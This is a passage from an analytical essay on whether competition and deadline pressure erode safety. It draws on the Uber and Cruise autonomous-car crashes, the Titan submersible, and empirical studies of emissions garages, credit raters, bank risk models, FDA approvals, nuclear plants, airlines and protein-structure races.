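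The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her previous positions. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then to brake at full force only if that could still prevent the crash. The operator in the driver's seat, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone.

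Uber had removed two other safeguards. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with its system on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the rest. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research organisation got similar results when it re-enacted the crash with a dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and could leave Volvo's braking on.

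The other missing safeguard was a second person. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a driver and a colleague who logged unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made logging simpler and that the change let it run more test cars.

Uber had reason to doubt that an operator working alone would stay alert. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, even though they checked the cabin videos infrequently. Uber should have responded by checking more often. But its self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

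Almost nobody outside the company was checking its safety either. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing a self-driving car with an operator inside. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Uber published its first self-assessment more than seven months after the crash. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California.

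The NTSB does not mention a competitor in its findings or its statement of probable cause. It blames the distracted operator first, then Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's own actions and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber may have wanted to run more cars because of competition, since several dozen companies were testing automated vehicles. However, Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators, so on this point Uber was less careful than a competitor rather than matching a looser standard. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested that Uber dropped the second operator partly because testing was going so well, a form of complacency that can arise without competition.

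### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco under state permits. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had learned that a Cruise car dragged the woman before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise staff planned to show officials a video of the accident and let the "video speak for itself". In three of the briefings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.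 The company gave the press a video that stopped just before the car hit the woman.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only part of the accident and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees said they had played the full video, and a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV saw. NHTSA received the full video within hours of its briefing, which supports Cruise's account, as does the employees' statement that they had discussed the dragging openly with the city's police and fire departments.

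SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) gives the more favourable reading of the inquiry in its title. But Quinn Emanuel, which conducted the inquiry, did not interview the regulators and relied mainly on documents and the recollections of Cruise's staff. Cruise also paid for the inquiry, as issuers pay for their credit ratings. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

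Even so, the lawyers criticised their client for "poor leadership" and "mistakes in judgment" (Fortune, 2024). *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) reports that they also criticised an us-versus-them attitude. The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. Fear of losing customers to another robotaxi firm could explain this preoccupation, but a company with no rivals would also care about such stories.

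Quinn Emanuel was not asked to assess the safety of the vehicles, so it could not say whether competition had affected Cruise's judgement of it. Dan Luu, in a commentary on the firm's report, explains Cruise's conduct as a clash of cultures. He thinks the conduct the lawyers condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that most big technology companies would probably have been less open than Cruise. If he is right, Cruise may simply have been following the habits of an industry where omissions seldom conceal an injury.

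### A submersible without a competitor

The submersible Titan imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its operator, OceanGate, had refused classification, in which an independent society of engineers checks a vessel's design and construction against published rules. No close competitor was pressing OceanGate to dive sooner or charge less.

The U.S. Coast Guard announced the results of a two-year inquiry in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). The investigators put most of the blame on how OceanGate designed, certified, maintained and inspected the vessel. The shipping news site PortNews adds that the carbon-fibre hull was uncertified, that OceanGate had not investigated structural anomalies from earlier dives, and that storing the vessel outdoors between seasons had probably weakened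 it. The company also suppressed safety concerns.

OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, designed the Titan and was piloting it when it imploded. He ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*. Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, noted that he was warned repeatedly. Rush staked his life on his judgement, so he probably trusted it. Overconfidence explains his disregard for the warnings better than competition does, although a company without a rival can still be short of money.

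### The four cases compared

| Case | Who assessed safety | Warning discounted | Outside check | What investigators said about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | The maker, on its own tests | Engineers' objections in 2006 and 2007 | EPA and CARB approval before sale | Named none; cited customer demand and marketability |
| Uber | The developer, without a safety division | 18 operators caught using phones | Voluntary federal report; no application in Arizona | Named none in the findings or probable cause |
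| Cruise | The developer | Outside the law firm's remit; after the crash, staff knew of the dragging but did not raise it | State permits | Studied disclosure, not the effect of rivals on vehicle safety |
| Titan | OceanGate, led by its chief executive | Repeated warnings to Rush; anomalies on earlier dives | Classification, which OceanGate refused | Put the main causes inside OceanGate |

Uber's decisions resemble Boeing's failure to redo its safety analysis after making MCAS more powerful. Uber had practical reasons for switching off Volvo's braking and for removing the second operator. Each change made the remaining safeguards more important, but Uber had no department whose job was to add up the risk. OceanGate likewise kept diving after getting new evidence about the hull from its own vessel. Volkswagen's later change to its software was different, because the engineers understood exactly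 what they were altering and the company lied about it.

A common remedy for ignored dissent is to give worried engineers a way to reach senior managers. Volkswagen's engineers reached them at least three times, but those managers were also responsible for getting the engines to market, and they approved the software each time. At OceanGate, the man who had designed the vessel made the final decision. After the Tempe crash, Uber moved its safety staff into a department separate from development and testing, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. That arrangement is better, provided that the people who receive such a request are not under pressure to refuse it.

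Incomplete disclosure also recurs, ranging from Volkswagen's lies to Cruise's silence while a video played. In both cases, regulators depended on the company's account until they received information from another source, which was a university's road test for Volkswagen and, according to the DMV, another government agency for Cruise. Uber had less to conceal from Arizona because the state had asked it for little information.

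Rivalry is documented only at Boeing. At Volkswagen there is good evidence of market pressure, but not of pressure from a particular competitor. For Uber and Cruise, rivalry is a plausible inference. In January 2019 Waymo, another developer of self-driving cars, was the only company with a California permit to test without a driver, so Uber and Cruise both had a competitor to catch up with. There was no close rivalry in the Titan case.

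The investigators did not discuss competitors, but that is weak evidence that competition played no part, because none of them needed to ask whether the firm would have behaved differently without a rival. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent the next accident, the Justice Department had to prove specific crimes, and Quinn Emanuel had to answer questions about disclosure. The Titan case is more informative because OceanGate discounted warnings and avoided outside scrutiny without a close competitor. The same behaviour at a firm that has one is therefore not enough to show that competition caused it.

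### AI with one job

Uber and Cruise were building AI for a defined task, which makes some parts of safety assessment easier. People broadly agree on what a car must not do, and engineers can replay a crash with new software. Uber did this with the Tempe accident and reported that its September 2018 version would have recognised Herzberg in time and stopped. This was the company's own simulation of a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle situations Uber had not anticipated.

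Even a defined task can produce situations that its designers did not account for. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met jaywalkers, yet the software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block. Cruise's car pulled over after a collision, which is usually sensible, but a person was underneath it.

Human supervision was a weak substitute for better software. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when they are rare. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A developer could count those trips as evidence that the car was safe, but they also gave the operator less reason to watch the road.

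Numbers that look like measures of safety can also mislead. California requires developers to report each year how often their software hands over control or an operator takes it. Critics cited by the NTSB point out that a developer can lower this count by letting its software keep control in riskier situations, while a cautious developer may report more handovers. If customers or investors use the figures to rank companies, the cautious developer may look worse.

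## Market data on inspectors, raters and reviewers under pressure

Researchers who study car inspections, credit ratings, bank loans and drug approvals can get records of good decisions as well as bad ones, and can compare decisions made under more pressure with those made under less. Accident investigators seldom have records of the good decisions. Unlike the economists who ran an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, the researchers below could not assign pressure at random, so their findings depend heavily on what they compared.

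The pressure on certifiers comes from different sources, and not all of it is competition. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, study garages that can lose customers to more lenient garages. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, study two rating agencies as a third one grew. In both cases, certifiers compete with one another. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, study German banks that needed less capital if they reported less risk, which would benefit a bank even if it had no competitors. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, study government drug reviewers who had a deadline but no competitors.

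| Who judges | Source of pressure | Does it need a rival? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York garages | Drivers can go to another garage | Yes | Garages with more and fewer neighbours |
| Moody's and Standard & Poor's | A third agency wants their business | Yes | Industries where Fitch grew faster and slower |
| German banks | Lower risk estimates reduce the capital they need | No | Different banks' estimates for the same borrower in the same year |
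| FDA drug reviewers | A deadline for each decision | No | Drugs approved just before the deadline and at other times |

### Garages that compete on leniency

In New York State, drivers take their cars to private garages for emissions tests, and most of these garages also do repairs. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. A garage can still attract customers by passing cars that should fail, and then keep their repair business for years.

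Bennett and colleagues obtained the results of all 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 garages carried out between 2007 and 2010. For each garage, they counted the others within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area. The pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each extra neighbour. Since 93% of cars pass, this means that roughly one in 80 of the cars that would have failed passed instead. The first neighbour seems to have about three times this average effect.

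Crowded areas could have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as better-maintained cars. To test for cheating, the researchers compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which stay unset until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one, so the trick worked better on older cars. Each extra neighbour raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

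This is good evidence of cheating, though not quite as clean as the rule change makes it look. Older cars fail more often, so anything that raises pass rates can raise theirs more.

The researchers also looked at 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities. These garages have no customers to lose, so the number of neighbours shouldn't affect their pass rates, but the estimates imply that the rates fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour. Crowded areas probably differ in some way that the researchers did not capture. If the same difference affects ordinary garages, the estimates would understate their leniency.

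Two other patterns fit the idea that garages cheat to win customers. Nearby garages had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which have few regular customers, responded to nearby garages about four times as strongly as established ones did.

The main objection is that garages choose where to open. A lenient owner may prefer a busy street where drivers already shop around for a pass. Lenient garages would then have more competitors nearby even if competition had not made them lenient. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively show that competition causes leniency.

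One more neighbouring garage accounts for very little of the total fraud. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York which estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail get a fraudulent pass. However, drivers will travel much farther than two blocks for a pass, so even a garage with no close neighbour may face competition.

### A second garage across the road

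An example with invented numbers shows how a neighbour can change a garage owner's decision. Suppose a car should fail its test, and its owner brings the garage $1,000 a year in repair profit. (Figures from Bennett and colleagues imply about $1,100 for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, before overheads.) The state catches one lenient pass in 500, and being caught costs the garage $50,000 in fines and lost business, so the expected cost of each lenient pass is $100.

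If no other garage is nearby, failing the car makes the customer 5 percentage points less likely to return. A lenient pass is then worth 5% of $1,000, or $50. That is less than the expected penalty, so the garage fails the car.

Now a second garage opens across the road and gets a reputation for passing any car. If the first garage fails the car, the customer is 15 percentage points less likely to return, so a lenient pass is worth $150. The first garage passes the car, even though the car and the penalty are the same as before.

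| | No neighbour | Lenient neighbour | Strict neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance that a failed customer returns | 5 points | 15 points | 8 points |
| Value of a lenient pass | $50 | $150 | $80 |
| Expected penalty | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Decision | Fail the car | Pass the car | Fail the car |

A customer whose car fails at one garage gains little by going to a second if that one is also strict, so the first can stay honest without losing much business. Both garages can therefore remain strict as long as each expects the other to. A new garage desperate for customers can disrupt this by being lenient, which may be why new garages matter so much in the New York data.

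The state could make garages honest again by catching more than three lenient passes in 1,000 instead of two. The example leaves out the income from repairing failed cars. That income gives a garage with no competitors nearby another reason to be strict, because its customers have nowhere else to take the work.

Bennett and colleagues found that failing a test made drivers 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, at least one for every garage, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. An owner who passed a few cars that should have failed therefore had a good chance of going unpunished.

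### Credit ratings as Fitch grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of US corporate bonds until a third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers and new business. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

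Becker and Milbourn used this unevenness to study the two older agencies' ratings between 1995 and 2006. They compared each industry with itself over time, after removing trends common to all industries. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, about one firm in five got a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The estimate fell to about one firm in nine when they followed the same firms over time and allowed for changes in the firms' finances.

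Higher ratings might just mean safer firms, so Becker and Milbourn also checked whether the ratings were still informative. Investors demand a higher return, or yield, on bonds they think are riskier. Where Fitch had a large market share, ratings matched yields about a third less closely and predicted default less well. When Fitch had 13% of the market, firms rated below "investment grade", the cut-off for many investors, were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms above it. When Fitch had 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

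The default figures rest on fewer than 200 defaults and come from a calculation that doesn't control for the firms' finances. With those controls, ratings still lose almost two thirds of their power to predict default as Fitch's market share goes from low to high. Ratings also rose more for firms with more debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

Becker and Milbourn think reputation is a more likely explanation than ratings shopping, in which a firm collects opinions and publishes the most favorable. Shopping is hard with US corporate bonds because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of them whether or not the issuer pays. On the reputation explanation, an agency puts effort into accuracy now because it brings in business later, once investors have seen that its ratings hold up. A new competitor takes some of that later business, so the agency has less reason to make the effort.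 This differs from the New York garages, where a customer whose car fails can go to another garage.

The main weakness of Becker and Milbourn's study is that Fitch did not expand at random. It might have grown fastest where defaults were becoming harder to predict, and then the older agencies would have done worse even if they tried just as hard. But the study found that accounting figures predicted default equally well where Fitch was strong, which counts against this explanation. Fitch's share was also unrelated to growth in an industry's debt or profits. When Becker and Milbourn used only Fitch's position in 1995 to predict its later share, the effect on ratings was larger, though they advise against relying on its size.

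The debate continued after these checks. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the same market with its own controls for where Fitch grew, and weighed the claim that competition inflates ratings against the claim that agencies protect their reputations.

Evidence from other markets is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study of insurance companies in which ratings became more informative after S&P began competing with the only existing agency. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. Competition between certifiers seems most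 likely to do harm when the firms they judge pay them and errors take years to come to light.

Becker and Milbourn left out mortgage-backed securities, whose ratings drew much of the blame for the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of these securities could avoid being rated by an agency by withholding information from it, so ratings shopping may have mattered much more in that market.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

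A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. A bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed. This is self-assessment, although the supervisor had to approve each model first.

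Approval took time, and banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. Behn and colleagues used the delay to compare banks' estimates. Suppose two banks had lent to the same company, and only one had moved its loan. Both had to estimate the company's chance of defaulting in the next year, but only the bank that had moved its loan could reduce its capital by giving a low estimate.

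Banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they did not, for the same company in the same year. For a typical borrower, that difference would cut the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests that they knew the borrowers were no safer. Behn and colleagues estimate roughly that if the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the loans under the new system.

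Supervisors approved a model only once they were comfortable with its reliability, so the loans that moved early may have differed from those that moved late. Comparing two banks' estimates for the same company deals with much of this problem. It also makes the financial crisis an unlikely explanation, because a shock to the borrower should affect both banks' estimates. The understatement was also greater at banks that were short of capital, a pattern that honest modelling errors would not readily explain.

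The banks do not seem to have lowered their estimated default rates for existing loans, since those estimates did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system. But in 2010, the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more than the estimates for loans made in the year before.

Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. A loan officer may know something bad about a borrower that the model omits, but nobody has much reason to add it when a low estimate saves the bank money. Such understatement is hard for a supervisor to catch, because many of the banks had more than 100 models with thousands of settings, and a supervisor might check them all without finding a false entry.

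None of this depends on competition, since a bank with no rivals would also prefer to hold less capital. But the reform did affect competition. Only the largest banks could afford the new system, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that stayed with the old one. Losing business to rivals whose risk figures were too low could have put pressure on smaller banks to be less careful too, but Behn and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

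### Medicines approved just before a deadline

The FDA's deadlines for reviewing new medicines date from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Critics at the time feared it would make the agency too dependent on drug company money. Since 1997 the target has been 10 months for a standard application and 6 months for a priority one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), and the FDA aims to meet it for 90% of new drugs. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports.

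Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn collected the approval times of new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that many approvals came just before the review deadline. Carpenter told Harvard News Office (2008) that this might have unintended consequences for safety. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved earlier or later. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, the deadline group later left the market or needed serious safety warnings at four to five times the rate of the other drugs.

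That group included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The evidence for the finding is the difference in rates. Vioxx is a memorable example but adds little to that evidence, because a list of notorious drugs has the same flaw as a list of notorious crashes.

The FDA disputed the study as soon as it appeared. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported in March 2008 that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. By July, Carpenter had conceded in a letter to the journal that the FDA was right about some mistakes in the data, though he said the agency's own records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe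 safety problems. Carpenter maintained that the study's conclusions held.

Fifteen percent of the 88 drugs is about 13. If the researchers misclassified three of those, the rate would fall to 11%, so a dispute over a few records matters a great deal. The four- to five-fold figure predates the correction and is best left out of any argument.

A more basic objection is that the drugs may differ. Reviewers might approve the easy ones early and use all the available time on the difficult ones, which would be riskier however long the review took. If so, the drugs approved after the deadline should be the riskiest, but in the original analysis they did better than those approved just before it. One possible explanation is that reviewers who missed the deadline used the extra time to find problems. Another is that reviewers let the deadline pass when they had serious doubts about a drug, so the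 dangers that remained among the drugs approved on time were the less obvious ones.

The FDA has no competitor in approving drugs for the US market, so the study is about haste, not rivalry. But a rival's launch date can act as a deadline, as it did for Tarn, the fictional battery maker that cut its fire tests short. Tarn was in a worse position than the FDA's reviewers, who knew their deadline when an application arrived and had nothing to sell. Tarn learned of its rival's plans partway through testing and would lose sales by finishing the tests.

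## Whether competition makes producers less careful

A rating agency or a garage that inspects cars sells its verdicts, so it can win customers by being lenient. Companies that run reactors or airlines sell electricity or flights, and carelessness may cost them money through breakdowns, higher insurance premiums or empty seats. Competition could therefore make them either more or less careful. The evidence is mixed. US nuclear plants seem to have been no less safe after their owners had to compete, but biologists racing to publish did faster but poorer work.

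### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Utilities with regional monopolies used to own most US nuclear plants. Regulators set prices that gave a utility a return on the money it had prudently invested, so it could earn about the same profit whether or not it ran a plant efficiently, as Benson explains in *Unbundling the Atom* (2019). From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities then sold about half of the commercial reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety, while others expected them to manage the plants better.

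In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at other reactors. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any lasting difference between the two groups and any trend they share. She found that safety improved after the sales on various measures. In an article for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she made the weaker claim that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

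The reactors also produced more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) put the gain at about 10%, mostly from fewer and shorter shutdowns. An owner who sells power from a 1,000-megawatt reactor at $40 per megawatt-hour loses nearly $1 million in sales each day the reactor is shut, which is a strong reason to prevent the faults that shut it.

The claim that safety improved is less well supported than the claim that it did not get worse. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined research that measured safety by unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting problems in the data and methods, they found that the effect of the sales was much smaller and less significant.

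Shutdowns are also an imperfect measure. An owner that puts off replacing an ageing pipe may avoid shutdowns for years while the risk of a serious accident grows, and serious accidents are too rare to compare. Some plants were also sold to companies that ran several others, and that experience may have offset any harm from competition. Unlike Boeing, the owners were not racing a rival to launch a new product.

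### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether an airline had more accidents after a less profitable year. She counted as an accident any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft, because fatal crashes alone were too rare to give precise results.

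Her model estimates an airline's accidents by multiplying its number of flights by an accident rate. That rate depends on the airline's operating margin in the previous year (operating profit as a share of revenue), the length of its flights, its experience and where it flies. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

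This estimate falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so she could largely rule out good management as the cause of both profits and safety. Small airlines accounted for much of the effect. Her estimates imply that the same rise in margin was associated with about 14% to 19% fewer accidents at small airlines, but she found no clear effect at the six largest.

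Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that don't result in an accident. Among small airlines, a profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, but among large airlines, higher profits were associated with more. These figures are less trustworthy than the accident counts because a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

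An airline can lose money for reasons other than competition, such as expensive fuel, so profitability is only an indirect measure of competition. Deregulation provided a more direct test. In 1978, Congress began to let airlines set their own fares and routes. Rose's *Fear of Flying* describes the fear at the time that airlines' good safety records might have depended on their competing on service because they could not compete on price. Her 1990 study found no rise in accident risk after deregulation.

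That is reassuring, but safety technology was improving throughout the period, and nobody can observe how safe flying would have become without deregulation. Rose's data end eight years after deregulation and leave out commuter airlines. The FAA's safety rules also stayed in force.

Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, he found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One possible explanation is that managers are most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would let them reach a target. If so, competition could be more dangerous when rivals are close than when a producer has little chance of winning.

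### Races to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out how the atoms in a protein are arranged. They grow crystals of the protein, photograph them with X-rays, fit a model to the results, and deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores every structure on the same technical measures, such as resolution, which resembles the sharpness of a photograph. Researchers can therefore measure how well a scientist did the work separately from how important the protein was.

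Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, analysed 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. In their model, a scientist who keeps working gets a better structure but risks losing the race to another team. The model predicts that scientists will rush important proteins most, because those proteins attract more teams. To estimate how important a protein looked beforehand, Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite its structure, using facts such as the protein's source organism and how many papers had already discussed the protein.

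"Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science" compares protein structures ranked near the top for scientific promise with those ranked near the bottom. The promising structures were about 60% more likely to have several teams racing to solve them. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large gap.

Hill and Stein tested whether promising proteins had lower-quality structures because they were harder to work on. Controlling for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. They also examined 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and published fewer than a fifth of their results in journals. Quality also fell with a protein's promise in these groups, but less steeply. After subtracting that decline,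 Hill and Stein attributed a quality gap of 0.4 standard deviations and a time gap of more than four months to competition.

Hill and Stein's evidence is weaker when they look directly at races that took place. Scientists in those races worked about five months faster, but their structures were of almost the same quality as others. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the races they fear, while the archive shows only those in which both teams came close to finishing. This is plausible, but it means the finding about quality depends on indirect measures of competition.

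They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists answered questions about an imaginary project. Biologists who were told that a competitor was very likely expected to finish in 11 months, while those who were told that one was unlikely expected to take 17. The first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. Only about one in ten of the invited biologists took part, and people may not do what they say they would. The answers are better evidence that competition causes haste than that it causes bad work. More than 8,000 scientists across several fields gave broadly similar answers.

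Other scientists later redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality, at a cost of roughly $120,000 per structure. Later work cannot reverse the deaths in an airline crash.

### When rivalry and care are compatible

Four differences between these industries may explain the results.

| | Nuclear plants | Airlines | Structural biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a failure cut the producer's own income? | Yes, a shutdown stops sales | Partly, through lost aircraft, passengers and higher premiums | Seldom, since a poor structure can still be published |
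| Can buyers see quality? | Hardly at all | Crashes, but not maintenance | Yes, the archive publishes scores |
| Is an inspector on site? | Yes | The FAA inspects, but not every flight | No |
| Does being first bring most of the reward? | No | No | A good deal of it, though less than scientists expect |

A firm has the most financial reason to be careful when a failure would come soon and the firm could still pay for it. A reactor owner, for example, loses sales on the day of a shutdown. An airline close to bankruptcy has less at stake, because its owners can lose only what they have invested. Rose suggests this as one possible reason unprofitable airlines have more accidents, though she could not separate it in her data from a simple shortage of money for safety.

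Visible quality seems to be a weaker safeguard than one might expect, because it makes little difference unless buyers care about quality and pay for it. Scientists rushed their work on protein structures even though anyone can look up a structure's quality score, because journals and colleagues also reward them for solving an important protein first. Competing nuclear plants did not measurably become less safe, although households cannot tell which power station their electricity came from.

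The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at US nuclear plants, and they remained when the plants changed owners. Hausman's results therefore show the effect of competition under constant inspection, and might not hold without it. Monitoring can also change a company's reporting more than its conduct. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers follow reporting guidelines more closely but did not make them take more care. Better reporting is still useful to a regulator, but it complicates studies that count reported events, since a better-monitored plant can look more dangerous simply because it reports more.

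Being first brings little advantage to a power station, which sells electricity every hour, but it matters much more in science. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a discovery received 21% fewer citations. Scientists had expected to lose 59%, according to a summary of the research quoted by iSchools, an association of information schools. People may therefore cut their work short to avoid a loss they greatly overestimate.

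Three industries are too few to show which difference matters most, especially since nuclear power and structural biology differ on all four. Tarn, the fictional battery maker, would be in a bad position on every one. Its batteries might not catch fire until years after Tarn had been paid, buyers could not test them in a shop, no inspector worked in its factory, and the first company to launch might take most of the spring sales.

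### Whether rivals can police each other

An accident at one company can also hurt its competitors, because the public may turn against the whole industry and the government may tighten the rules for everyone. Each firm therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but also to let them pay for safety improvements while it does little itself.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Lenox (2004) recounts in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the US chemical makers' trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and dealings with the community. Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public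 distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that US factories report to the EPA. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The abstract concludes that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

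Lenox's later paper describes three ways such a programme can fail. Dirty companies may join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label (adverse selection). A member may relax once the label protects it (moral hazard). And a company may leave the hard work to others, since it benefits from the industry's better reputation anyway (free riding). In *Policing Pollution*, Gunningham (1994) considered Responsible Care far-reaching and sophisticated, but identified similar collective action problems.

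King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, so the slower progress may partly reflect which companies joined. They also measured routine pollution, which is a poor guide to the risk of another Bhopal. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said the chemical industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. An industry representative replied that the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

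The US nuclear industry had set up a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees describes its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sends teams of specialists, including staff from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public but presents them to the assembled chief executives, so those with badly run plants have to face their peers.

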